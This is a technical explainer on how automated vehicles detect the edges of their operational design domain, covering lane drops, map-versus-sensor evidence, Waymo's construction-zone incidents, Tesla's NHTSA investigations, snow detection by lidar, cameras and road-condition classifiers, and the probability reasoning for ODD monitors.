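At a permanent lane drop, the lane becomes too narrow for a car before the lines meet. Suppose a lane 3.6 metres wide narrows evenly to nothing over 180 metres. A car 1.9 metres wide no longer fits after 85 metres, and if it needs 30 centimetres of clearance on each side, the lane is too narrow after 55 metres. A map that records the end of the lane as the point where the lines meet would then place the boundary 125 metres too late.

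A lane closure at roadworks may not be on the map. *UN Regulation No 157* lists road construction and missing lane markings as unplanned events, and the system must issue a transition demand when it detects them. The original version (2021) required sensors to cover the car's own lane and the lanes on either side for at least 46 metres ahead.

At 60 km/h, a car travels 46 metres in less than three seconds. If it first detects the cones at that distance, it can still stop by immediately braking at about 3 metres per second squared, but someone who was reading cannot be expected to take over in time. The system has to merge or stop in the lane by itself, so the ability to merge matters most when there is the least warning.

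### Evidence from a map

A lane-level map stores the path of every lane, its type and the lanes it connects to. Once the car has identified its lane, it can follow these connections and find, for example, that the lane leads to a ramp in 900 metres. Localisation provides the car's position, usually by combining satellite positioning with sensor detections of features such as lane markings, poles and barriers, which software matches to the map.

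Suppose the car is in the middle of the rightmost through lane, with an exit lane to its right. Both lanes are 3.6 metres wide, so the line between them is 1.8 metres from the car's centre. If the lateral position error is normally distributed with standard error σ, the probability of placing the car beyond that line is

P = 1 − Φ(1.8/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Standard error σ | Distance to the line in standard errors | Probability of placing the car beyond the line |
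|---|---|---|
| 1.8 m | 1 | 16% |
| 0.6 m | 3 | 0.13% |
| 0.1 m | 18 | Negligible |

A positioning error that places a car in the exit lane when it is in the through lane produces a false exit detection. If the car is in the exit lane, the same error in the opposite direction can cause a missed exit.

Even 0.13 per cent is too high for a system that relies on position alone. A commuter who passes 20 exits a day, with one independent reading at each, would get a false exit detection about every 37 days. The 0.13 per cent also assumes that the car is centred. If it drives half a metre to the right of centre, the probability at σ = 0.6 metres rises to 1.5 per cent.

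Averaging readings helps only if their errors are independent. Averaging nine independent readings would reduce a standard error of 1.8 metres to 0.6 metres, but satellite errors change slowly, so nine readings taken within a second share most of their error.

The probability for 0.1 metres is negligible only if the error is normally distributed. A localiser that matches the wrong line to the map can place the car exactly one lane away while reporting an uncertainty of a few centimetres. Such errors do not follow a normal distribution, and they probably matter more than random noise in a good system. Counting lanes inward from the barrier or the edge of the road gives a separate check.

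Frontage roads, which are local roads running parallel to a highway, cause a similar problem because the car's estimated position can fall on the wrong road. Random noise rarely causes this error if the roads are 15 metres apart, but signals reflected from buildings can shift a satellite position by more than that. The car is also easy to misplace just after it leaves the highway, while the two roads are still close together, and software that assumes it stayed on the highway may keep it there on the map for some time. An elevated highway and the street below it are harder still to tell apart, because both have the same horizontal position.

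A map can also be out of date. If a road authority repaints a through lane as exit-only, every car using the old map makes the same error there. Better localisation does not help, because the error is in the map.

### Evidence from the sensors

Cameras and lidar detect the road's current markings, signs and barriers. Markings wear away, and removed lines can reappear in low sun or on wet asphalt. A truck can hide a sign during the few seconds when the sign is readable. A sign above a ramp may be visible from the through lane, so the system has to match each sign to its lane.

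At the nose, two lines diverge and the space between them can look like a lane. In March 2018, a Tesla using Autopilot, a level 2 driver-assistance system, steered into such a space on a highway in Mountain View, California, and hit the barrier at its far end, killing the driver. The NTSB listed the assessment of risks related to the operational design domain among the safety issues.

Barriers are more durable than paint, but they do not show where an individual lane leads. A system therefore needs a map to know what lies ahead and sensors to detect what has changed since the map was made. The two are not fully independent. When snow covers the lane markings or wear removes them, the car loses both direct evidence of the lanes and one of the features it uses to locate itself on the map.

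### Combining the two

A simple rule is to continue automated driving only if the map and the sensors both allow it. The NDS Association's *NDS.Live Specification* (2026) describes a map format that supports this rule. A server marks roads or individual lanes as ALLOWED or PROHIBITED for a given driving system. The car must never activate the system on a prohibited road or lane, and on an allowed one it still checks its own sensors. The permission can depend on the time of day, which is useful for lanes that change direction at rush hour.

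Requiring both the map and the sensors to show that the car is inside its domain reduces missed exits from the domain but increases false ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the map wrongly includes 1 per cent of the stretches outside the domain and the sensors miss 2 per cent of them. If the errors are independent, the car drives itself on only 0.02 per cent of those stretches. But if each source also wrongly excludes 1 per cent of the stretches inside the domain, automated driving is unavailable on about 2 per cent of them. Shared causes of error would raise the 0.02 per cent figure.

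The NDS design covers activation, whereas a car that is already driving also needs to know how far ahead the boundary lies. Zenseact, a Swedish developer of driving software, applied for a patent on a method for this, published as the European Patent Office's *Method and System for Estimation of an Operational Design Domain Boundary* (2023). The method has these steps:

1. The car checks, partly from its own sensors, that it meets the conditions of its ODD.
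2. It uses fixed features along the estimated route to calculate a first exit boundary.
3. It obtains data from at least one other vehicle further along the route.
4. It evaluates those data against an ODD assessment scheme, to find out whether the conditions hold around the other vehicle.
5. It sets a second exit boundary from the result and controls the driving feature accordingly.

For example, the map may show the car's exit 12 kilometres ahead, while a vehicle 4 kilometres ahead reports cones across the lane. The car then plans for a boundary at 4 kilometres. Because the evaluation uses the ODD conditions of the car's own feature, the other vehicle can have different limits and only has to report what it detects.

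The patent application describes a design but provides no evidence of how well it works. The method also needs an equipped vehicle to have passed the closure, so the first one to arrive gets no warning. Suppose 2,000 vehicles an hour use the road and 1 per cent of them send data. If they arrive at random, the first report comes on average three minutes after the crew closes the lane. At night, when crews often work, the average wait rises to half an hour if traffic falls to 200 vehicles an hour.

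### Mapped highways or the driver's judgement

General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are level 2 systems that allow hands-free driving only on roads the companies have approved in advance. The car compares its position with a map of these roads, which serves as a geofence, as do the mapped routes that AVSC recommends. General Motors has approved some undivided highways, which the UN definition would exclude. This check only needs to identify the right road, so a position error of a few metres rarely matters except near ramps and frontage roads.

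Tesla's manual described Autopilot as designed for limited-access highways with no cross traffic and clear lane markings. However, NTSB investigators found that the software let drivers activate it on any road with adequate lane markings, regardless of road class.

On 1 March 2019, a driver on US Highway 441 at Delray Beach switched on the steering function of his Tesla Model 3 9.9 seconds before a truck crossed the road in front of him. Neither he nor the car braked, and he died when the car went under the trailer at 69 miles per hour.

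The NTSB report gives the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause, and Tesla's failure to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for as a contributing factor. A highway-only limit would have stopped Autopilot from steering on that road, but no one can know whether the driver would then have been watching.

After a similar crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers build in such a limit. The agency rated the other five manufacturers' responses acceptable, while Tesla did not formally respond. During the Mountain View investigation, Tesla told the agency that ODD limits "are not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems" because the driver decides where the system is suitable.

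Tesla's argument is partly correct, since SAE makes the driver responsible at level 2 for noticing that the road no longer suits the feature. But SAE's definition of an ODD covers any driving automation feature, and Tesla itself had published ODD limits. The strongest practical objection is that drivers are poor at monitoring automation, as the NTSB and other researchers have found, while a limit in the software does not depend on their attention.

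Detecting the type of road does not seem to have been the obstacle. According to the NTSB, how soon Autopilot warned a driver who had let go of the wheel depended partly on the type of road. Tesla's software therefore already distinguished between roads in some way, although the NTSB does not state how accurately.

The NTSB also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to develop a way of verifying such limits. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to do so and would act on defects as it found them. In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States. The software update added warnings and further checks when a driver uses the steering function away from controlled-access highways, but it did not restrict the function to those highways. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether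 the update was sufficient.

### Why Waymo stopped driving on freeways

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to notice a closed lane. The company began offering freeway rides in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026 after its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. The Reuters report *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes* (2026) adds that the company was also working on the problem of flooded roads.

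Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes six events on 11 and 19 April in which Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. Road authorities had planned these closures, so a map with up-to-date closures could have kept the cars away even though they did not recognise the signs.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. According to the NHTSA filing, the system may have wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. In the first case, the system may have detected the cones correctly and the planner still steered between them, an error that better boundary detection would not prevent. The filing does not give the number of cars affected by each cause.

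A passenger described a similar ride on Highway 101 that month in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). He said the car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away".

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority over other hazards, and slow down when the car detects that it may be in one. The company also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones better and give remote staff more ways to help a car that enters one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and KJZZ (2026) reported in late July that riders in Phoenix were gradually getting their freeway routes back.

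HeadTopics' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* reports that three cars were involved in another construction-zone incident on 5 November. The next day, another car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed its freeway ban on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day.

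These incidents show that the update did not eliminate the failure. Calculating how often the updated software misses a closure would also require the number of closures that the cars handled correctly. Waymo said the recent construction-zone encounters caused no collisions or injuries.

According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the ban will stay in place until Waymo shows that its corrective action is effective. The DMV will then review evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Meanwhile, Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

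## Detecting the onset of snow

No map shows where snow will begin, so a car needs its own sensors or outside data to detect it. Snow also involves several events that begin at different times. For example, dry flakes might start falling at two o'clock and melt on a road that is still warm. Half an hour later the snow starts to settle, and it soon hides the lane markings. Tyres pack it down, so by three o'clock the road offers much less grip. Trucks throw slush onto the car's camera windows. The snowfall stops at five, but then the wind picks up and blows loose snow across the road until late in the evening.

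A feature that excludes "snowy weather" could leave its ODD at any of these moments. The falling-snow clause of the three-clause rule applies only while the precipitation is snow, so the rule would miss snow blowing under a clear sky until drifts covered enough of the lane. Changing the clause to "while snow is in the air" would fix this.

The table lists the five events, with the signal that probably changes first on a car with cameras, lidar and radar.

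| Event | First signal | Other causes of the same signal |
|---|---|---|
| Flakes in the air | Stray lidar points close to the car | Spray, exhaust vapour, dust |
| Snow over the markings | The camera loses the lane lines | Worn paint, dried road salt, glare |
| Lower grip | Wheels slip when the car brakes or accelerates | Wet leaves, gravel, standing water |
| Snow or ice on a sensor | A blurred patch that stays in the same place | Mud, insects, condensation |
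| Blowing snow | Stray lidar points low over the road | Dust, ground fog |

### What flakes do to lidar, radar and cameras

Lidar is usually the first sensor to show the onset of dry snow because it can detect single flakes. Suppose a laser beam is 10 millimetres wide when it leaves the sensor and widens by 3 millimetres per metre. At 5 metres the beam is 25 millimetres wide, so a flake 5 millimetres across blocks about 4 per cent of it. At 50 metres the beam is 160 millimetres wide, and the same flake blocks only 0.1 per cent. The reflected light also spreads on its way back, which makes the return from the far flake another 100 times weaker. Altogether, the sensor receives about 4,000 times less light from the far flake than from the near one.

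Light snow appears in lidar data as scattered points, mostly near the car. Perception software often deletes such points before it looks for vehicles and pedestrians. The number of deleted points is a useful measure of how much material is in the air, and it rises as soon as the first flakes fall. Spray behind a truck or exhaust vapour on a cold morning also produces stray points, so the count alone does not identify snow. However, spray mostly appears behind other vehicles, while snow appears on all sides of the car.

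Snow also weakens the beam on its way to distant objects, but this effect becomes important later. At an optical range of 3 kilometres, snow removes only 18 per cent of a pulse over the trip to an object 100 metres away and back.

Automotive radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long. Dry snow reflects them much less than the same mass of raindrops does, so radar can keep tracking vehicles in snow that fills the lidar data with stray points. Radar is therefore useful for driving in snow but poor at detecting it. Wet snow affects radar more, and slush on the bumper in front of the antenna can absorb much of the signal.

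A camera on a moving car records nearby snowflakes as streaks, because a car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 30 centimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second. The streaks stand out against a dark truck, or in the headlights at night, but are hard to see against a pale sky. Snow also reduces contrast, though only slightly at first. At an optical range of 3 kilometres, a vehicle 100 metres ahead keeps about 90 per cent of its contrast. A monitor that relies on image degradation will therefore detect light snow late or not at all.

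### Snow on the road and on the sensors

A few millimetres of fresh snow can hide a lane marking. White paint stands out because asphalt reflects little light, but once snow covers both, they look almost equally bright to the camera. Lidar also finds markings by their brightness, so it loses them at about the same time and cannot serve as an independent check. Worn paint can also make lines disappear, and dried road salt can turn a bare road nearly white, so neither missing lines nor a white road proves that there is snow.

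Lower grip is harder to detect before it becomes dangerous. A car can estimate grip from wheel slip, which compares the speed of the tyre's surface with the speed of the car. During braking,

s = (v − ωr)/v

where v is the car's speed, ω the wheel's rate of rotation and r its radius. A freely rolling wheel has a slip of about 0 and a locked wheel a slip of 1.

A cruising car needs very little grip, which makes a slippery road hard to detect. At 30 metres per second, a 1,800-kilogram car needs roughly 500 newtons to overcome air and rolling resistance, or 3 per cent of its weight. Packed snow can provide roughly 20 to 30 per cent and ice about 10 per cent, so the car can drive onto ice with hardly any slip. Gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared needs 20 per cent, so the first clear reading of grip may come when the driving system brakes and the car slows less than intended.

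Subramanian and Büker (2024), in *Study of Contactless Computer Vision-Based Road Condition Estimation Methods*, add that a tyre can't measure a slippery patch until it reaches it, which is too late to warn that vehicle. The measurement is still useful to vehicles further back. Waymo describes each of its cars as a "mobile weather station" that shares data with the rest of the fleet in the city.

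How much snow sticks to a sensor depends on temperature as well as on how much snow falls. Flakes near 0 °C are wet and cling to surfaces, while much colder flakes are dry and mostly blow off. Software can distinguish a blocked sensor window from falling flakes because the blocked patch stays in the same place in every image.

According to KUNC's *Waymo has arrived in Denver* (2026), Waymo says its new vehicles have a cleaning system that keeps snow and ice off the sensors. Such a system removes one reason for leaving the ODD, but it also makes sensor blockage less useful as a sign of snow, because the sensors may stay clean while the road is covered.

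Wind of roughly 8 metres per second or more can lift loose, dry snow from the ground, and most of the grains travel within about a metre of the surface. A roof-mounted lidar may still detect distant vehicles above this layer while the road itself is invisible, so its range alone would suggest good conditions, and a weather report would show a dry day. Wind speed, together with the time since the last snowfall or thaw, gives a better warning, because snow that has melted and refrozen forms a crust that the wind cannot easily lift.

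### Thermometers, rain sensors and weather reports

Many cars already have a rain sensor, which shines infrared light into the windscreen at an angle where dry glass reflects all of it. Water on the outside lets some of the light escape, and the sensor measures the loss. Dry snow touches the glass at only a few points, so it has little effect until it melts. The sensor therefore tends to miss cold, dry snow and to register wet snow as rain. Wiper speed has the same errors when the sensor controls it. A driver's choice of wiper speed reflects human judgement, but drivers also use wipers to clear spray and dirt.

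Air temperature can rule out snow but cannot confirm it. Snow is very unlikely at 10 °C, but it can reach the ground at 2 °C because flakes take time to melt. A car's thermometer measures air temperature, but grip depends on the temperature of the road. On a clear night, a road surface at 0 °C radiates about 315 watts of heat per square metre and may receive only about 240 back from the sky, so it can cool to several degrees below the air temperature. Clouds return more heat, so the difference is smaller on cloudy nights.

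Weather stations beside the road measure the surface directly, but each covers only one point. If stations are 40 kilometres apart along a highway and a band of snow 10 kilometres wide lies across it, there is a 25 per cent chance that a station is inside the band. A car travelling at 30 metres per second crosses the band in less than six minutes.

Weather radar covers the gaps between stations, but it measures snow high in the air. A beam tilted up by half a degree is about 1.5 kilometres above the ground 100 kilometres from the radar, partly because the Earth curves away beneath it. Snow can form below that height, or evaporate before it lands. Forecasts are therefore better suited to stopping a whole fleet than to finding the kilometre where snow begins.

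Better processing can make up for part of this. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety in Cold Climates*, Almkvist, David and colleagues (2023) studied how automated vehicles could avoid unnecessary ODD exits in winter. They compared two ways of estimating the road's surface temperature, with data from roadside stations and from vehicles that measured air temperature and road condition. The first simply used the car's air thermometer. The second used a road weather model, which calculates the road's temperature and typically accounts for sunlight, heat radiation, wind and heat stored in the ground.

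The researchers measured each method by the area under a curve that plots correct warnings against false ones at every threshold. An area of 1 means perfect separation of risky and harmless cases, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The thermometer reached 0.917 and the model 0.985. This means the thermometer ranks a randomly picked risky case and harmless case in the wrong order about 8 per cent of the time, and the model 1.5 per cent. The share of risky cases detected rose from 67 to 94 per cent.

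Cold roads are often not slippery, however, because road crews salt them. The vehicles in the study often measured wet or moist surfaces at temperatures below freezing. Almkvist and colleagues found that a dashboard camera may not reliably distinguish wet roads from icy ones. They calculate that a camera combined with the air thermometer would detect 93 per cent of slippery occasions, but with a rate of false warnings as high as 73 per cent.

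If 73 per cent of warnings are false, detecting 93 of 100 slippery occasions would mean about 344 warnings, 251 of them false. If the figure is instead the share of harmless occasions that cause a warning, automated driving would end needlessly on nearly three in four of them. Either rate would make a feature meant for winter driving almost useless. The road weather model should allow vehicles to stay within their ODD for longer, but its 94 per cent concerns estimates of road temperature and the 93 per cent concerns slippery roads, so the two figures do not show which method detects more ice.

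### Cameras that classify the road

A camera can capture the road surface before the tyres reach it. Usually, software crops the image to the road ahead, and a neural network classifies it as, for example, dry, wet or snowy. Subramanian and Büker review this work as a way of detecting ODD exits. The earliest study they describe, from 1998, sorted 69 pictures into five classes with 52 per cent accuracy. Recent networks mostly score above 90 per cent.

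Subramanian and Büker warn that these scores can mislead because the datasets contain many pictures of some conditions and few of others. If a set of 1,000 pictures contains 950 dry roads, 30 wet ones and 20 snowy ones, a network that always answers "dry" scores 95 per cent but misses every snowy road. Driving data have the same imbalance. According to *Is Waymo ready for winter?*, snow often makes up less than 5 per cent of Waymo's data, and rarer conditions a fraction of a per cent.

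Developers can compensate for rare classes by giving them more weight in training. One network in the review did this on RSCD, a dataset of a million road patches, and reached 87.67 per cent accuracy. RSCD's creators had reached 89.02 per cent with a network of a different design. That difference in design may explain the lower score, so the score does not show that the correction failed. A network that finds more of the rare icy roads may also make more mistakes on the common dry ones, and overall accuracy counts every picture equally. For an ODD monitor, the developer needs to know the share of snowy roads that the network detects and the share of bare roads that it wrongly classifies as snowy.

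Many datasets leave out ice, so a network trained on them has to put an icy road into another class, likely "wet". If it does, a car that is permitted to drive on wet roads would not detect that it had left its operational design domain. Even a network trained on ice can fail in bad weather. The review reports a test that used 800 pictures of black ice, in which a detector's average precision, a score that counts both missed and false detections, was 92.5 per cent in clear weather and 54.6 per cent in fog. Such a small dataset makes these figures uncertain, but the drop is too large to ignore.

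Another network reached 97.36 per cent on pictures from a car's front camera, partly by learning features of the sky and the surroundings. This works as long as grey skies and white fields coincide with snowy roads, but the network could wrongly report snow on a ploughed, salted road through white fields. The first minutes of a snowfall are also difficult, because the sky already looks wintry while the road is still bare.

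Cutting out only the road removes these misleading cues, but a distant patch contains less detail. On RoadSAW, a set of 720,000 road patches, the network's score fell with the patch's distance from the camera. Its score for the road just in front of the bumper is therefore a poor guide to its performance 100 metres ahead, which matters more at highway speed.

How well these networks work in places they were not trained on is largely unknown. If developers divide the frames of one drive at random, nearly identical pictures end up in both the training and test sets, and the score mostly reflects memorization. A fair test uses a different region, winter and camera. Subramanian and Büker call for such tests because the datasets come from different parts of the world and vary in their classes. They also report that a network trained on RoadSAW scored only 0.78 per cent for wetness on similar but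 unfamiliar data. Random guessing among four classes would score around 25 per cent, so this figure may be a misprint, or the labels of the two datasets may not have matched.

More pictures of the same kind do not seem to solve the problem. One network reached 76.89 per cent when trained on 2 per cent of RSCD and 89.76 per cent when trained on the full training set, so fifty times as much data added about 13 percentage points. Pictures from other places may help more than further pictures from the same roads.

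A monitor could also use the network's uncertainty, treating unfamiliar pictures as a possible exit from the operational design domain. Adding 90,759 snow pictures to RoadSAW raised the overall classification score from 61.6 to 70.9 per cent but lowered the measure of how well the network estimated its uncertainty. According to the review, the network became worse at identifying unfamiliar pictures probably because it had learned to represent different conditions too similarly.

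Some researchers estimate grip directly instead of classifying the road surface. One network was trained on 48,791 roadside pictures with measured grip values and reached an average error of 15 per cent. If that means 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, the method can distinguish dry asphalt from ice but cannot reliably distinguish ice from packed snow.

Subramanian and Büker also require that the monitor, whichever of these methods it uses, keep working while the vehicle is leaving its ODD, because otherwise it cannot report the exit. A network trained only on light snow may fail in heavy snow, when its output matters most.

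### Every dataset has its own "snow"

Subramanian and Büker found that a dataset's classes depend on how its collector sees winter conditions, the location and the labelling method. The table compares five of the datasets they describe. The last column is a judgement about which class in each dataset would cover a common sight, a white road with two bare wheel tracks.

| Dataset | Classes | Reported score | Likely class for bare wheel tracks |
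|---|---|---|---|
| 69 pictures, 1998 | Dry, wet, tracks, snow, icy | 52% accuracy | Tracks |
| 28,000 pictures from vehicles | Bare, partly snow-covered, fully snow-covered, unrecognisable | 99.4% accuracy | Partly snow-covered |
| 15,000 pictures from roadside cameras | Dry, snowy, wet or slushy | 99.1% accuracy | Snowy, or wet or slushy |
| Winter Road States, 5,061 pictures | Dry, wet, partly snow, melted snow, fully packed snow, slush | 86.5% accuracy | Partly snow or melted snow |
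| RoadSC, 90,759 pictures, combined with RoadSAW | Freshly fallen, fully packed or partially covered snow, plus 12 classes without snow | 70.9% F1 score | Partially covered |

The F1 score combines missed and false detections, so it is not directly comparable with accuracy. Still, both scores tend to be highest when the classes are few and very different. A network that scores 99 per cent at separating bare roads from snow-covered ones may have no skill at classifying roads in between, because images of these can be rare or labelled "unrecognisable".

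The review does not report how often two people disagree about the same picture, but an example shows how much different labelling thresholds could matter. Suppose labellers call a road snowy from 10 per cent cover in one dataset and from 50 per cent in another. If snow cover grows evenly from nothing to the whole lane in 40 minutes, two networks that reproduce their labels perfectly would report snow after 4 and 20 minutes. A car travelling at 30 metres per second would drive about 29 kilometres in the 16 minutes between.

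If the ODD allows up to 20 per cent snow cover, the vehicle leaves it after 8 minutes. The first network signals the exit 4 minutes early and the second 12 minutes late, although each would score 100 per cent on its own test set. A developer can find a network's implicit threshold by testing it on roads with measured snow cover and recording where its output changes from "bare" to "snowy".

Instruments can replace some of the human judgement in labelling road pictures. RoadSAW groups its pictures into four ranges of water film thickness, measured by a sensor, while the snow pictures in RoadSC were labelled by hand. Networks score lower on RoadSAW than on many hand-labelled sets, perhaps partly because people can label only what a picture shows, and a fraction of a millimetre of water may be invisible in it. A low score on sensor-based labels can therefore be more informative than a high score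 on human labels.

Road-surface labels also cannot replace weather labels. In most of these datasets, a picture of a wet road with large snowflakes in the air is labeled "wet", because the labels describe only the road. A car whose ODD excludes falling snow needs a second classifier or a lidar measure to detect it.

### How Waymo's limit has moved

The limit changes as a system improves. In July 2025, a Waymo representative said the company had not yet validated its system for driverless operation in snow or with snow on the ground (Denver Gazette, 2025). Three months later, Waymo described snow as "a spectrum of conditions", from a light dusting to a whiteout, and said its cars had driven tens of thousands of miles in it. Waymo says its software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when it detects lower traction. The company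 gives no error rates for this classification, and no visibility or snow depth at which its cars would stop.

In *Is Waymo ready for winter?*, Waymo says that its fifth-generation system can handle cold weather and light snow, and that it designed the sixth for severe winter. The same snowfall could therefore be outside the ODD of a fifth-generation car but inside that of a sixth-generation car. A monitor that works for both would have to report quantities such as visibility or snow cover, not just "snow", so that the software can compare them with each vehicle's limits.

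Waymo announced its preparations for Minneapolis in November 2025 and said it had made "great strides" towards operating in heavier snow (Waymo, 2025). It got less practice in Denver the following winter than it could have hoped for. Hannah Metzger reported in Westword that the city was having its hottest and driest winter in nearly a century. In March 2026, Waymo released footage of its cars on slushy streets in six places. Hunt (2026) noted that the Philadelphia street had only a light dusting and had just been ploughed, while cars in New York, Denver and Detroit met harder conditions. Waymo also said it was learning how each city responds to snow. That response affects the boundary of the operational design domain as much as the weather does, because streets may be clear by morning in one city but stay covered for a week in another after the same snowfall.

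When Waymo opened its Denver service to the public in September 2026, CBS News' *Waymo begins offering rides in Denver* called the city an important testing ground because of its winters. In October, Waymo began testing in Detroit without a specialist at the wheel, at first offering rides only to its employees (*Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities*, 2026).

Waymo is still testing in snow, so neither step means that driverless cars may carry passengers through a snowstorm. Alaska's governor announced heavy-snow tests in Fairbanks in November 2026, and RedState's *Robotaxis in Fairbanks?* (2026) reports that a specialist will be at the wheel. City planners there mentioned ice fog and road markings hard to see through ice.

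Progress of this kind can make detection harder. An ODD that excludes all snow ends at the first confirmed flakes, which lidar can detect early. Once a system is allowed to drive in light snow, its monitor has to distinguish light from moderate snow, a judgement of degree on which human labels and weather scales disagree most. The system can operate for more hours, but the boundary of its ODD is less certain.

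### The inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a level 2 feature, so the driver has to supervise it. It detects the road ahead with cameras alone. When Tesla began to remove radar from its system in 2021, it introduced software meant to detect when the cameras' view has become too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a federal investigation into whether that software works.

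The agency opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and found nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency named glare and airborne particles as conditions that degrade the cameras.

Tesla began an update of the detection software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. It probably would have made no difference in the other six, and it might not have prevented the collision even in those three. The software's failure rate cannot be calculated from the nine crashes, because nobody counted the drives on which it gave a timely warning. Tesla also told NHTSA that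 limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

The case bears on snow because a camera-only car has little independent evidence of how well its cameras can see. A car with lidar and radar can compare them with the camera and treat a sudden disagreement as a warning. FSD has to determine from the camera images themselves whether they are still good enough. No vehicle is visible on an empty road in either dense fog or clear weather, so the software must recognise from the lower contrast that seeing no vehicle in fog doesn't show that the road is empty.

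On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which examines a suspected defect in more depth. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and was still open in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla which reduced-visibility conditions the system can and cannot recognise. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction to the view after it first appears (the detection delay), and how much longer it takes to issue an alert and to disengage. The letter gives glare, fog and airborne dust as examples, but its definition covers anything in the air that hinders the system and that the vehicle cannot clear, so heavy falling snow would arguably count too.

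When a fog bank or dust cloud lies across the road, an investigator can tell from the video when the detection delay begins. Snow that thickens over 20 minutes has no such starting point, so its detection delay can be measured only after someone sets the visibility below which the view counts as obstructed.

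## Deciding from uncertain signals that the boundary has been reached

Stray lidar points, missing lane lines and a white road all have several possible causes, so an ODD monitor needs a rule for when the evidence is strong enough to report that the vehicle has left its ODD. Such a rule can miss a departure, report one that hasn't happened, or report a real one late.

Reducing missed exits, false reports or delay usually worsens one of the others, and only a better signal can improve all three at once. Suppose a monitor counts stray lidar points near the car and reports snow when one scan contains more than 50. With a threshold of 20, it would catch lighter snow but also mistake the spray behind many lorries on wet roads for snow. With a threshold of 100, it would ignore the spray but miss the light snow. Requiring ten scans in a row above 50 would remove many false reports but delay every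 report.

*Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) applies the theory of this trade-off between delay and false alarms to finding objects in video. It points out that without a limit on false alarms, the best rule is to report a detection in the first frame. An ODD monitor that followed this rule would never report the boundary late, but its immediate false alarms would prevent the car from driving itself at all.

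A threshold on a single reading performs poorly even when the detector is good. For example, a snow detector might fire on 95 per cent of checks in snow and 1 per cent of checks in clear weather. At one check per second, it would produce about 36 false reports that the vehicle has left its domain in an hour of clear weather.

### What one alarm is worth

Suppose it is snowing at 1 in 1,000 checks. Of 100,000 checks, 100 take place in snow, and the detector fires on 95 of them. The other 99,900 take place in clear weather, and it fires on 999 of them. After one alarm, the probability of snow is therefore

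P = 95 / (95 + 999) = 8.7 per cent

or about 9 per cent. Most alarms are false because clear weather is so much more common. If the detector checks again and its errors are independent, it fires a second time on about 90 of the 95 snowy checks and 10 of the 999 clear ones. After two alarms, the probability of snow is 90 per cent.

The same calculation is simpler with odds, the probability of snow divided by the probability of no snow. Each alarm multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.01 = 95, and each silent check multiplies them by 0.05/0.99, or about one twentieth.

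The result depends heavily on the starting probability. If a forecast puts the chance of snow at 1 in 10, a single alarm raises it to 91 per cent. On a hot day, when the chance is one in a million, even two alarms leave it below 1 per cent. A monitor can therefore use forecasts and thermometers to set the starting probability for snow, and a map to set it for road types. If the camera loses sight of the median barrier 40 kilometres before the mapped end of the motorway, a hedge or a lorry is a more likely explanation than the motorway having ended.

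### Successive frames repeat the same mistake

A second alarm from the next camera frame adds much less evidence than an independent alarm would. At 30 frames per second, neighbouring frames show the same sky through the same windscreen, so they share most of their errors, as do satellite positions taken within a second of each other.

Suppose that on 0.6 per cent of clear drives a film of dried road salt makes the detector fire on every frame, and that random noise sets it off on another 0.4 per cent of frames. The false-alarm rate is still about 1 per cent. Suppose also that the detector catches 95 per cent of snowfalls and fires on every frame in them. After one alarm the probability of snow is 9 per cent, as before. A second alarm on the next frame rules out nearly all the random errors but none of those caused by salt, so the probability rises only to about 14 per cent and stays there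 even after a thousand more alarms.

Some ambiguity is in the scene itself. *Physically Interpretable* (2024) shows two images from a driving simulator that look nearly identical despite having different weather settings. A second frame of the same scene does not help distinguish them either.

Engineers who build safety arguments for perception face the same problem. *The missing link* (2021) separates the error rate on single frames from the rate of hazardous sequences of errors. In its example, a car repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle, miscalculates that vehicle's speed and turns left in front of it. The relationship between the two rates can change with conditions, because precipitation can cause a run of errors. A developer who measures how errors cluster in clear weather therefore cannot assume that they cluster the same way in snow.

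*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found a similar effect in simulations of a car following another vehicle. The share of runs without a collision rose with the share of time the car detected the vehicle ahead, but only up to about 75 per cent. The length of the longest gap in detection mattered much more.

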